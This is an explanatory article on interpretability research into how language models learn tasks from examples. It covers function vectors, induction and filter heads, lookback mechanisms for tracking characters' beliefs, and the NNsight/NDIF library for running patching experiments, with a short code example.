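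Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In one zero-shot test of GPT-J, accuracy with the vector was 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for past tenses. Across another 34 tasks, it averaged 46.1%. The vector had little effect in this model on a few tasks, including synonyms and the sport a person plays.

The team tried 20 other layouts to see whether the vectors depend on the format of the original prompts. Average zero-shot accuracy was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. They also put the query into ordinary sentences and added the antonym vector at each step as GPT-J wrote five tokens. The antonym appeared in 46% to 68% of cases, depending on the sentence, compared with less than 3% without the vector. With the French vector, the model sometimes translated the word and then went on writing in French, although the examples had contained only single words.

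### Why it isn't a word-vector offset

Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think that a function vector is not just another word-vector offset. Researchers have long known that adding such an offset, a fixed vector, to a word's vector can lead to a related word, for instance from a country to its capital.

First, some tasks go in circles. If a single offset *v* turned every word into its antonym, then

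big + *v* = small and small + *v* = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2*v* = big, so *v* = 0 and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. The problem remains even if each sum only has to be closer to the antonym than to the original word. Yet the antonym function vector works in both directions. Similarly, adding a "next day" offset seven times would have to return to the same day, so the offset would have to be zero. But with the vector for "next item", GPT-J correctly answered "Monday" for "Sunday" and "January" for "December".

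Second, the words associated with a vector don't fully explain its effect. When the researchers converted function vectors into ranked lists of words, many lists contained possible answers. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", while the antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "negate". The researchers then constructed other vectors that matched the probabilities of the top 100 words almost perfectly. Replacing the original antonym vector with the constructed one cut zero-shot accuracy from 48.2% to 4.8%.

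Matching the probabilities of all 50,000 or so words brought accuracy on antonyms back to 39.6%, but accuracy on capitals reached only 29.0%, compared with 83.2% for the real vector. The recovery on antonyms is weak evidence against the argument, because a vector with far fewer than 50,000 numbers can vary little once all those probabilities are fixed.

Third, the effect depends on which layer the researchers add the vector to. It is strong in the early and middle layers and falls to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. If the vector only moved the hidden state towards the answer, adding it near the end should work at least as well, because fewer later layers could interfere. The later layers must therefore be processing the vector.

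### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reported a similar effect at the same time. It describes in-context learning as compressing the examples into one **task vector**, which then controls how the model processes the query.

The two teams differ mainly in how they obtain and use the vector. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), which adopts the method of Hendel and colleagues, collects a hidden state at one layer from prompts with examples. It then substitutes that vector for the hidden state at the matching token of a prompt without examples. A function vector contains only the outputs of selected heads, and the experimenter adds it to the existing hidden state. The poor zero-shot result for averaged hidden states is therefore not a fair test of task vectors, because Todd and colleagues added those averages to the hidden states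 instead of replacing them.

Later papers often treat the two as one discovery. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), for instance, credits both teams with discovering task vectors. How the model forms such a vector is less clear, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

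### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to build a new task from the vectors of others. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task was to copy the first item ("Italy"), another was to give the first item's capital ("Rome"), and a third was to copy the last item ("France"). They combined the three vectors to get one for the last item's capital ("Paris"):

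*v*(last capital) = *v*(last copy) + *v*(first capital) − *v*(first copy)

Subtracting "first copy" should remove "take the first item" from the second vector and leave "give the capital". The table compares three ways of specifying the combined task to GPT-J, using ten examples in the prompt, a function vector extracted directly from examples of the task, or the calculated vector. This time the researchers included queries that the model gets wrong.

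| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Maker of the product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

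The calculated vector did better than prompting the model with ten examples on three of the eight tasks. Todd and colleagues think this works because choosing a word from a list and transforming it may be separate processes in the model, and two parts of the vector can trigger them independently.

On the other tasks, the calculated vector did worse than the examples, and on French it failed almost completely. But the extracted vectors also did badly on most of these tasks, and the calculated ones usually matched or beat them. In Llama 2 70B, the calculated vector was at least as good as the extracted one on all eight tasks, yet it reached only 17% accuracy on French, compared with 84% for ten examples. These failures therefore suggest that function vectors of any kind trigger some tasks poorly, more than they suggest that adding vectors fails to combine their tasks.

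The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is harder to explain this way. Its calculated vector for the last country's capital scored 37%, about half the extracted vector's 73%. Since the same sum worked well in a smaller and a larger model, whether vector addition works seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

### The task itself or a trigger for it

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference to a function in a computer program. The reference identifies which function to run but doesn't contain the function's instructions. On this view, the antonym vector causes other parts of the model to find antonyms but doesn't contain the procedure for finding them.

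The vector's loss of effect in later layers supports this view, as do the words the vector makes more likely. When the researchers added the vector for capitals to a prompt about South Africa, the largest increases were for the beginnings of "Pretoria", "Johannesburg", "Durban" and "Cape Town". "London" and "Moscow", which ranked highly when they decoded the vector by itself, became only slightly more likely. The vector is the same for every country, so the information about South African cities must come from the rest of the model.

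Adding one of these vectors is enough to trigger a task, but this doesn't establish that models rely on them in ordinary in-context learning, where they might use another mechanism. One way to check is to remove the heads that produce the vector and see whether the model can still learn from examples.

### Function vectors or induction heads

The main rival explanation involves **induction heads**, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major part in in-context learning in general, including in large models.

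Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens and measuring how strongly each head attended to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. They identified function-vector heads with the method of Todd and colleagues, using 26 tasks. The top 2% of heads of each type did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five.

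They then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 other tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads, but this was misleading because function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, so some of the strongest induction heads perform both functions. When the researchers kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. When they instead kept the top induction heads, removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

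This is strong evidence that large models depend on function-vector heads when they learn a task from a few examples. The comparison somewhat favours those heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on similar tasks but selected induction heads for their behaviour on random text. Testing on different tasks reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Ablating a head removes everything it does, so the damage may not come only from losing the function vector.

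The results conflict less with the earlier work than they seem to. The 2022 study measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Long texts often repeat names and phrases, so it makes sense that copying would help. The test for induction heads also covers only exact repetition, while the Northeastern group later described "concept induction heads", which copy a word's meaning.

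Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In seven Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved during training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, but none became induction heads later.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex one. Alternatively, function-vector heads may still copy while also doing other things, which would lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt find this less likely, because removing the function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. As a more direct test, they propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

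### Instructions and examples

Function vectors come from examples, but people more often describe a task in words, as in "Give the antonym of the following word". If a function vector were the model's general representation of a task, both kinds of prompt should produce it in the same way. Guy Davidson and colleagues tested this in 2025 by extracting vectors from instructions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Davidson's team found that models mostly use different heads for instructions than for examples.

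Yang and colleagues, who include Todd and Bau, looked for something the two kinds of prompt share. They converted each head's output into a ranked list of words and found heads whose top words describe the task, which they call **lexical task heads**. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 produced words such as "cities" whether the prompt asked for Japan's capital or gave examples of other countries and their capitals. When the prompt asked which company makes a product, the same head produced "companies". For antonyms, other heads produced "opposite" and "reverse". Most function vectors, by contrast, decode to possible answers or to nonsense, although the antonym vector also gives words about reversal.

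The researchers studied 17 tasks. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. To test the heads' causal effect, the researchers averaged their outputs over one kind of prompt, multiplied the averages by a constant, and patched them into a prompt with only a query. Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have the same effect. So the heads seem to carry information about the particular task in a form that doesn't depend on how the prompt expresses it.

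These heads may help explain why small changes in wording can change a model's accuracy so much. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms varied by a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly. When the researchers increased the heads' outputs in prompts that had failed, some of the answers became correct, and the heads that retrieve the answer also gave it more weight. This suggests that the lexical task heads direct the heads that produce the answer, much as a function vector triggers later layers, rather than producing it themselves.

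An ambiguous example can also activate heads for the wrong task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended task was to name the maker, but North Korea is also the missile's country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with the Hwasong-6 example activated the "company" heads less and the "country" heads more than prompts with clear examples.

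The definition of a lexical task head is loose. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its top ten words is on a list that the researchers wrote for the task. They found similar heads when they varied these limits and when they had language models write the lists. The patching results are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on whether the words look right to a person. But the heads could restore only about 10% of performance on some tasks and up to about 90% on others, and all 17 tasks are easy to describe in a word or two. Yang and colleagues therefore see these heads as only part of how a model represents a task, alongside function vectors.

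## How models copy, filter lists and track beliefs

A function vector can trigger a task, but it doesn't show how the model does it. In several studies since 2024, the Northeastern group has tried to describe step by step how models carry out tasks. A **mechanism** here is a sequence of steps in which attention heads store a piece of information at one token, look it up from another, and move it to where the model uses it.

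Each attention head performs a kind of search. From the current token's hidden state it computes a *query* vector, and from each token it can draw on it computes a *key* and a *value*. (These are separate from the keys and values of the associative memory that ROME edits.) The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention it gets:

attention to token *i* ∝ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The head then adds up the values, weighted by attention. The query and keys therefore determine how much of each value goes into the head's output.

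The induction heads described earlier are the simplest example. Suppose a text contains "Privet Drive" and each word is a single token. A head in an earlier layer records at "Drive" that "Privet" came before it. When "Privet" appears again, the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "Drive" and copies it.

One way to test an explanation of how a model finds its answer is to swap one piece of information between two prompts and predict the new answer in advance. This is a better test than finding an attention head that attends to the right word, which doesn't prove the explanation. If a vector represents "the third item", copying it into a prompt with a different list should make the model name the third item of that list, even if that item is the right answer to neither prompt. A vector that merely correlates with the right answer is unlikely to have this effect.

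### Copying tokens and copying words

Many words consist of several tokens. Llama-2-7b, for instance, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to the word's meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model combines such pieces into one item. They trained linear probes to identify a token and its neighbours from the token's hidden state. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of names and multi-token words, but not at other tokens.

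The team used the size of the drop to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that the model treats as units. For Llama-2-7b, they found about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. The search missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names. The drop is clear on average, but it does not reliably show whether a model treats a particular phrase as a unit. A linear probe may also fail because the information has changed form. The study includes no interventions to show that the model uses the combined item.

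Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested this causally by looking for heads that copy whole words (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025). Their prompts repeated a string of random tokens followed by a name or word, such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They recorded each head's output just before the model had to repeat the word, then patched it into a prompt that had something else in place of the first copy. This should make only "w" more likely if the head copies one token at a time, but should also make "ax" more likely one step later if the head copies the whole word.

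They found both kinds in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and called them **token induction heads** and **concept induction heads**. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", the token heads attend to the word's first token and the concept heads attend to its last. No head had more than a third as much effect on the second token of a random sequence, so the concept heads do not simply copy several tokens at once.

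The researchers ablated each kind of head and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or convert. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying nonsense. Removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head is enough for that.

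With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased text it would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, it changed "in many cases" to "many times", and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop more compactly. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people can grasp a word's meaning without access to its spelling. One patient, described in 1966, read "canary" as "parrot".

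The concept heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. The team patched the outputs of 80 of them from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, and Llama-2-7b gave the word from the Spanish prompt in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word. The researchers had selected the concept heads for copying names, mostly English ones, so their effect on translation is good evidence that they do more than copy names.

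The two routes aren't completely separate. Some heads attend to both the next token and the end of the next word, and the routes were harder to tell apart when every word was a single token. The results of removing token heads were also less clear in Pythia-6.9b than in the other models.

### Training a model to copy less

Some concept heads in OLMo-2-7b copied single tokens earlier in training, much as many function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Perhaps models have to learn copying before they can learn other tasks from examples. Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing this by removing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test by removing most of the incentive to copy.

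Their method, Hapax, ignores the model's prediction of a token during training if that token has already followed the same previous token in the text. If "Privet Drive" appears twice, for example, the model isn't trained to predict the second "Drive", though the text itself stays unchanged. For a model with a billion parameters, the rule ignored predictions for 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

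By the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random tokens. Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain this. After 5,000 steps, a model that ignored the same number of tokens at random copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

The researchers then tested 34 tasks that require an answer not found in the query, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples each. Because some tasks have few possible answers, the right one often appeared among the examples by chance. They excluded such examples in a second version of the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

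| Type of task | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

A model can therefore learn such tasks without first becoming good at copying, and the two models learned them at about the same time. Function-vector heads and concept heads also developed in the Hapax model. Its higher score in the last column doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at the tasks. The ordinary model tends to copy more from the examples, which always produces a wrong answer when none of them contains the right one.

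The study also helps explain why researchers had linked copying so closely to in-context learning. The measure from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which compares predictions of the 50th and 500th tokens, rose suddenly in the ordinary model as copying emerged. In the Hapax model it got worse, even though the model could still learn from examples. When Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that a model could predict by copying, the sudden rise disappeared.

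Hapax weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them, so the remaining ones may still have helped. The main results come from one training run of each model, although the team reports similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters. Both models were also weak, averaging around 20% accuracy, and a larger model might depend on copying differently.

### Symbols without a fixed meaning

The tasks above let a model use what it knows about words. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed that help by training small transformers on letters whose meaning changes with every prompt. Each letter stands for an element of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another, such as adding hours on a clock. The model sees facts like "ab = c" and has to complete a new one.

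Take a clock with three hours, 0, 1 and 2, and call them *k*, *m* and *r*. The prompt gives "mm = r" and "mk = m" and then asks for "mr". The model doesn't know which letter is which hour, but it can still work out the answer:

1. The three letters belong to the same group, so the answer must be *k*, *m* or *r*.
2. In a group, combining *m* with two different elements never gives the same result.
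3. *m* has already produced *r* and *m*, so the answer is *k*.

Todd and colleagues call this closure-based cancellation. They also expected the model to copy facts it had already seen, reverse them (using "ab = c" to answer "ba"), recognise the identity element (0 on the clock, which leaves other elements unchanged), and chain several facts together. They wrote prompts that were each solvable by only one of these strategies.

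| Strategy | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a fact | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reversing a fact | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Recognising the identity | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Cancellation | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Chaining facts | 60.2% | 56.5% |

The model had four layers with eight heads each, and a single head did most of the copying. Its indirect effect was 0.91, and no other head exceeded 0.08. The same head copied reversed facts, with an effect of 0.48. Copying a reversed fact can give the wrong answer because "ab" and "ba" differ in some groups, but the head usually promoted the letter it attended to even then.

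When a question contains the identity, one head makes both letters in the question more likely and the copying head makes the identity less likely, which leaves the other letter as the answer. To test this, the researchers took a question without an identity and shifted the hidden state in the direction that marks identity questions. The model then gave almost equal scores to both letters. Adding a false fact that made one of them look like the identity suppressed that letter, as predicted.

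For cancellation, they looked for a 16-dimensional part of the last layer's attention output that holds the set of possible letters. When they swapped this part between prompts, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. But they had chosen the dimensions by training for those answers, so the figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Probes could also identify which letters belong to the group from these dimensions, which makes the interpretation more plausible.

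The model did almost perfectly on groups of eight elements that were not in its training data. It did worse on structures that obey fewer rules and failed on magmas, where any two elements can combine into any element. That failure is unsurprising, because the known facts of a magma can't be used to work out the missing ones. Earlier studies of models trained on ordinary modular arithmetic, where each number keeps its own token, found that the models represent numbers as periodic waves. Here the models used relations between symbols instead, so the mechanism seems to depend on the task as well as the architecture. These transformers were trained only on algebra, so it is still unknown whether a large language model reasons this way about unfamiliar symbols.

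### Filtering a list

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found that Llama-70B uses largely the same attention heads to find items in a list that meet different conditions, such as being a fruit or being a vehicle. At the end of the prompt, the query of such a **filter head** represents the condition, while each item's key represents what that item is. The head attends to the items whose keys match the query.

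To test this idea, the researchers used two prompts with different lists, one asking for a fruit and the other for a vehicle. They copied only the filter heads' queries from the first prompt into the second, and in 86.3% of cases the model then preferred the fruit in the second list. They had found these 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, by learning a sparse selection of heads from 1,024 other examples.

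Several controls support the claim that the query holds a condition rather than an answer:

- Queries from a prompt whose list contained no fruit at all still worked in 80% of cases.
- When the researchers also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases.
- Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made a query for "fruit or vehicle", which worked in 65% of cases.

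The same heads did almost as well when the condition was a person's profession (83.6%), but less well for nationality (50.4%) or the country of a landmark (57.6%). They failed when the model had to find a word that rhymes (4.1%). The mechanism therefore handles meaning, and the model must detect rhymes in some other way. Patching the same number of heads of other types worked in 0.2% of cases for function-vector heads and 8% for concept induction heads, so filter heads seem to be a distinct type.

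The team also stopped the filter heads from bringing information to the end of the prompt. They used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, and found a new set of heads for each task.

| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose it from lettered options | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
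| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The heads are essential for picking out an item, but not for counting matches or checking whether one exists. Counting also requires finding the matches, so the model must have another way to find them, which Sen Sharma and colleagues have not identified.

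The order of the prompt matters too. When the question came before the list, moving the queries had almost no effect. The researchers suspected that, with this order, the model checks each item while reading it and stores the result at that item as a *flag*. To test this, they put a flag on the wrong item.

Suppose a prompt asks for a vehicle and then lists "plum, bus, violin". The researchers would replace the hidden states of "violin" with those from a prompt asking for an instrument, where "violin" was the right answer. They would replace the states of "plum" and "bus" with those from prompts where these were wrong answers. "Violin" should now be the only item with a flag. They would also replace the states at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt asking for a fruit.

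When the researchers replaced those final states in the early or middle layers, the model chose the flagged item, although neither question had asked for it. The flags had little influence when the question came after the list, because the model couldn't have judged the items while reading them. Programmers call these two strategies *eager* and *lazy* evaluation. The model doesn't switch completely between them, since queries taken from question-first prompts still worked 39.8% of the time when the researchers moved them to question-last prompts.

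### Which object is in which box

Filter heads match items by meaning, which doesn't help when the prompt creates an arbitrary link. In "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, Box F contains the", nothing about apples suggests Box F. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama-7B solves such puzzles with seven boxes, and why further training on arithmetic makes it better at them.

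They traced the routes between heads backwards from the answer and kept 72 heads in four groups:

1. One group gathers information about each phrase at the earlier mention of the box.
2. At the second mention of the box, another group picks up the position of the right object.
3. A third group passes this position to the last token.
4. A fourth group uses the position to find the object and copies its name.

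To show that these heads pass on a position, the team took two prompts with different boxes and objects. The answer to the first prompt was its first object, a document, and the answer to the second was its third object, a computer. Patching the position heads from the second prompt into the first tended to make the model answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt. The same method did not reveal what the first group of heads does, so its role is a guess based on where those heads attend.

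The researchers then kept only the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. They replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and left the MLP layers unchanged.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a low-rank adaptor | 82% | 73% |
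| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored at most 1%, so the circuit that the trained models rely on was already in the original model. The circuit also works better after arithmetic training, since its 72 heads alone then outperform all of Llama-7B.

To find the source of the improvement, the team patched activations between models instead of between prompts. They ran Goat-7B and Llama-7B on the same puzzle and copied the outputs of one group of heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to Goat-7B's accuracy. This could work only if both models encode the information in much the same way.

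Fine-tuning also recruited more heads for the same roles, which qualifies the title's claim that it "enhances" existing mechanisms. When the researchers searched for the circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, each circuit had 175 heads, including most of the original 72. The patches between models included the extra heads, so the experiment can't separate their contribution from improvements in the original ones. Prakash and colleagues say that one task and three trained models are too few to show that fine-tuning usually works this way.

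### What a character believes

The following year, the group used the same idea of tracking positions to explain how models answer questions about belief. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories about two people who each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if the character can't know.

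The researchers describe the model's procedure as a series of **lookbacks**. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier token alongside the *payload*, the information the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. An attention head forms a query from the pointer and a key from the address, and when the two match, it copies the payload to the later token.

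The reference information here is an *ordering ID*, which marks a character, object or drink as the first or second of its kind. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" leads to these steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for Bob and the bottle hold the IDs "first character" and "first object". Carla and the cup are second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the token "beer" holds copies of Bob's and the bottle's IDs as an address. Its payload is its own ID, "first drink".
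3. The question brings Bob's and the bottle's IDs to the last token as a pointer. They match the address at "beer", so the last token receives "first drink".
4. "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to find the first drink in the story and retrieve the word "beer".

If the question were about Bob and the cup, the pointer would combine "first character" with "second object". No drink has that address, so the answer would be "unknown".

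In the most convincing test, which concerns the last step, the researchers took a story where the answer was "coffee", the second drink, and another with different drinks where the answer was "tea", the first. They copied the hidden state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it at layers after 56, the model answered "tea", as it would if the state already contained the word. When they copied it at layers between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, so the state at those layers must hold something like "first drink" rather than the name of any drink.

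Storing addresses makes sense for a model that processes text from left to right. The question identifies the character only after the story ends, so the model can't prepare the answer while it processes the story. The filtering task posed the same problem when the question came after the list.

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he knows about the coffee. The model then seems to use a third lookback. Patching the sentence about observation from another story changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink only in layers 10 to 23, while patching the question and the answer position worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, changing the answer required both patches. We would expect this if one place holds an address and the other a pointer, and the two have to match. The researchers think the payload of this lookback is the ID of the character being observed,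 but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

The prompts also make the task easier by stating that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and by instructing the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. The experiments therefore show how a model applies a stated rule about who saw what, which is only a small part of understanding other minds. Prakash and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of conscious reasoning.

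### Beyond the test prompts

Each belief experiment used 80 pairs of stories built from a few templates, limited to stories the model answered questions about correctly. Three of the 15 models the team tried (Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) answered more than 80% of questions correctly both with and without the sentences about observation. The experiments covered these three and found the same sequence of steps in each. The weaker models may use a faulty version of the mechanism or a different one.

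With three characters, all three models could answer questions about characters who don't observe each other, and Qwen used the same lookbacks as before. None could answer reliably when some characters observed others. The lookback for observation may not extend to larger groups, but the team did not study the failures.

The researchers also tested BigToM, an existing set of more varied and natural stories. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the pointer to the answer appeared in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before, but in a substantially different part of the hidden state. The procedure seems to carry over better than its exact encoding, so a tool trained to read beliefs from one kind of story might fail on another. The team calls this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow most of the swaps that the other experiments needed.

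The evidence for filter heads covers more variation in wording. Their queries still worked when the researchers changed the layout of the list or moved the queries to a prompt in another language, and they worked in about 80% of cases when the list had seven wrong items. But the prompts were still lists with an explicit question, and the heads' limited role in counting shows that even a closely related task can use a different mechanism.

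Studies by other researchers support some of the individual steps. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported that models link entities to their properties using what they called binding IDs. Qin Dai and colleagues then found the ordering IDs that the belief study builds on. Tom Lieberum and colleagues found heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla that select the letter of a multiple-choice answer partly by its place in the order. These studies used different tasks and models, which makes it more likely that language models commonly track items by position. None of them tested the full sequence of lookbacks.

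## Running an experiment inside a model hosted elsewhere

The belief experiments included Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 810 gigabytes. Many laboratories use high-end graphics processors (GPUs) that hold 80 gigabytes each, so a researcher needs at least 11 of them just to hold the weights. Companies that sell access to large models store the weights themselves, but they don't let users intervene between layers.

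To deal with this, the Northeastern group combined its NNsight library with NDIF, which keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs NNsight experiments on them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) described the original design of both and measured their speed. The group has since replaced a central part of that design.

### Code between a model's steps

Most research models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. PyTorch lets a researcher attach a *hook*, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its calculation. The hook can record that part's output or change it before the next part uses it. Hooks can implement every kind of intervention described so far, from ablating a unit to patching an attention head.

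With hooks, the experiment runs in the same program as the model, on the same machine. This hardly matters for a small model, but for a large one, the researcher has to divide the model among many GPUs and make the experiment work with the divided version. To repeat the experiment, another laboratory has to rebuild the whole setup.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted researchers to write only the experiment while someone else ran the model. Researchers also had to be able to express anything they could write in PyTorch on their own machines. Many users had to be able to share one loaded model, since otherwise each would need enough GPUs for a private copy.

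### A trace, line by line

An NNsight experiment is called a *trace*. The one below ablates a hidden state in GPT-2 XL and checks which word the model predicts next. It uses the interface of version 0.8.4, from November 2026, as documented on the library's package page, NDIF's *nnsight*.

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2-xl", dispatch=True)
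layer = model.transformer.h[17]

with model.trace("The Space Needle is in downtown"):
    before = layer.output[0, -1].clone().save()
    layer.output[0, -1] = 0
    answer = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(answer))
```

After the import, the lines do the following:

1. `model = …` fetches GPT-2 XL from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and loads its weights.
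2. `layer = …` gives a short name to one of the model's 48 layers. Python counts from zero, so number 17 is the eighteenth.
3. `with model.trace(…)` opens a block. The indented lines take effect while the model processes the prompt.
4. `before = …` reads the layer's output for the first prompt (0) and its last token (−1), which is a hidden state. It copies the vector and saves the copy. Without `clone()`, the next line would overwrite the saved vector as well. Without `save()`, NNsight would discard it at the end of the block.
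5. `layer.output[0, -1] = 0` sets that hidden state to zero, and the later layers continue from the zeros.
6. `answer = …` takes the model's scores for every possible next token and saves the number of the highest-scoring one.
7. `print(…)` turns that number back into text.

To run the same experiment on a model with 70 billion parameters, the researcher registers a key for NDIF and changes three lines:

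```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B")
layer = model.model.layers[17]

with model.trace("The Space Needle is in downtown", remote=True):
```

The first line no longer includes `dispatch=True`, so NNsight builds a copy of the model that has the names and shapes of all the parts but not the weights. This copy is small enough for a laptop. The second line changes only because Llama's layers have a different name. In the third, `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF. The indented lines stay the same, and `before` and `answer` come back to the researcher's computer as if the model had run there.

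This makes it easy to develop an experiment on a small model and then move it to a large one. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, recommends this approach. The researcher still has to choose a suitable layer in each model, since layer 17 of 48 may do something quite different from layer 17 of 80.

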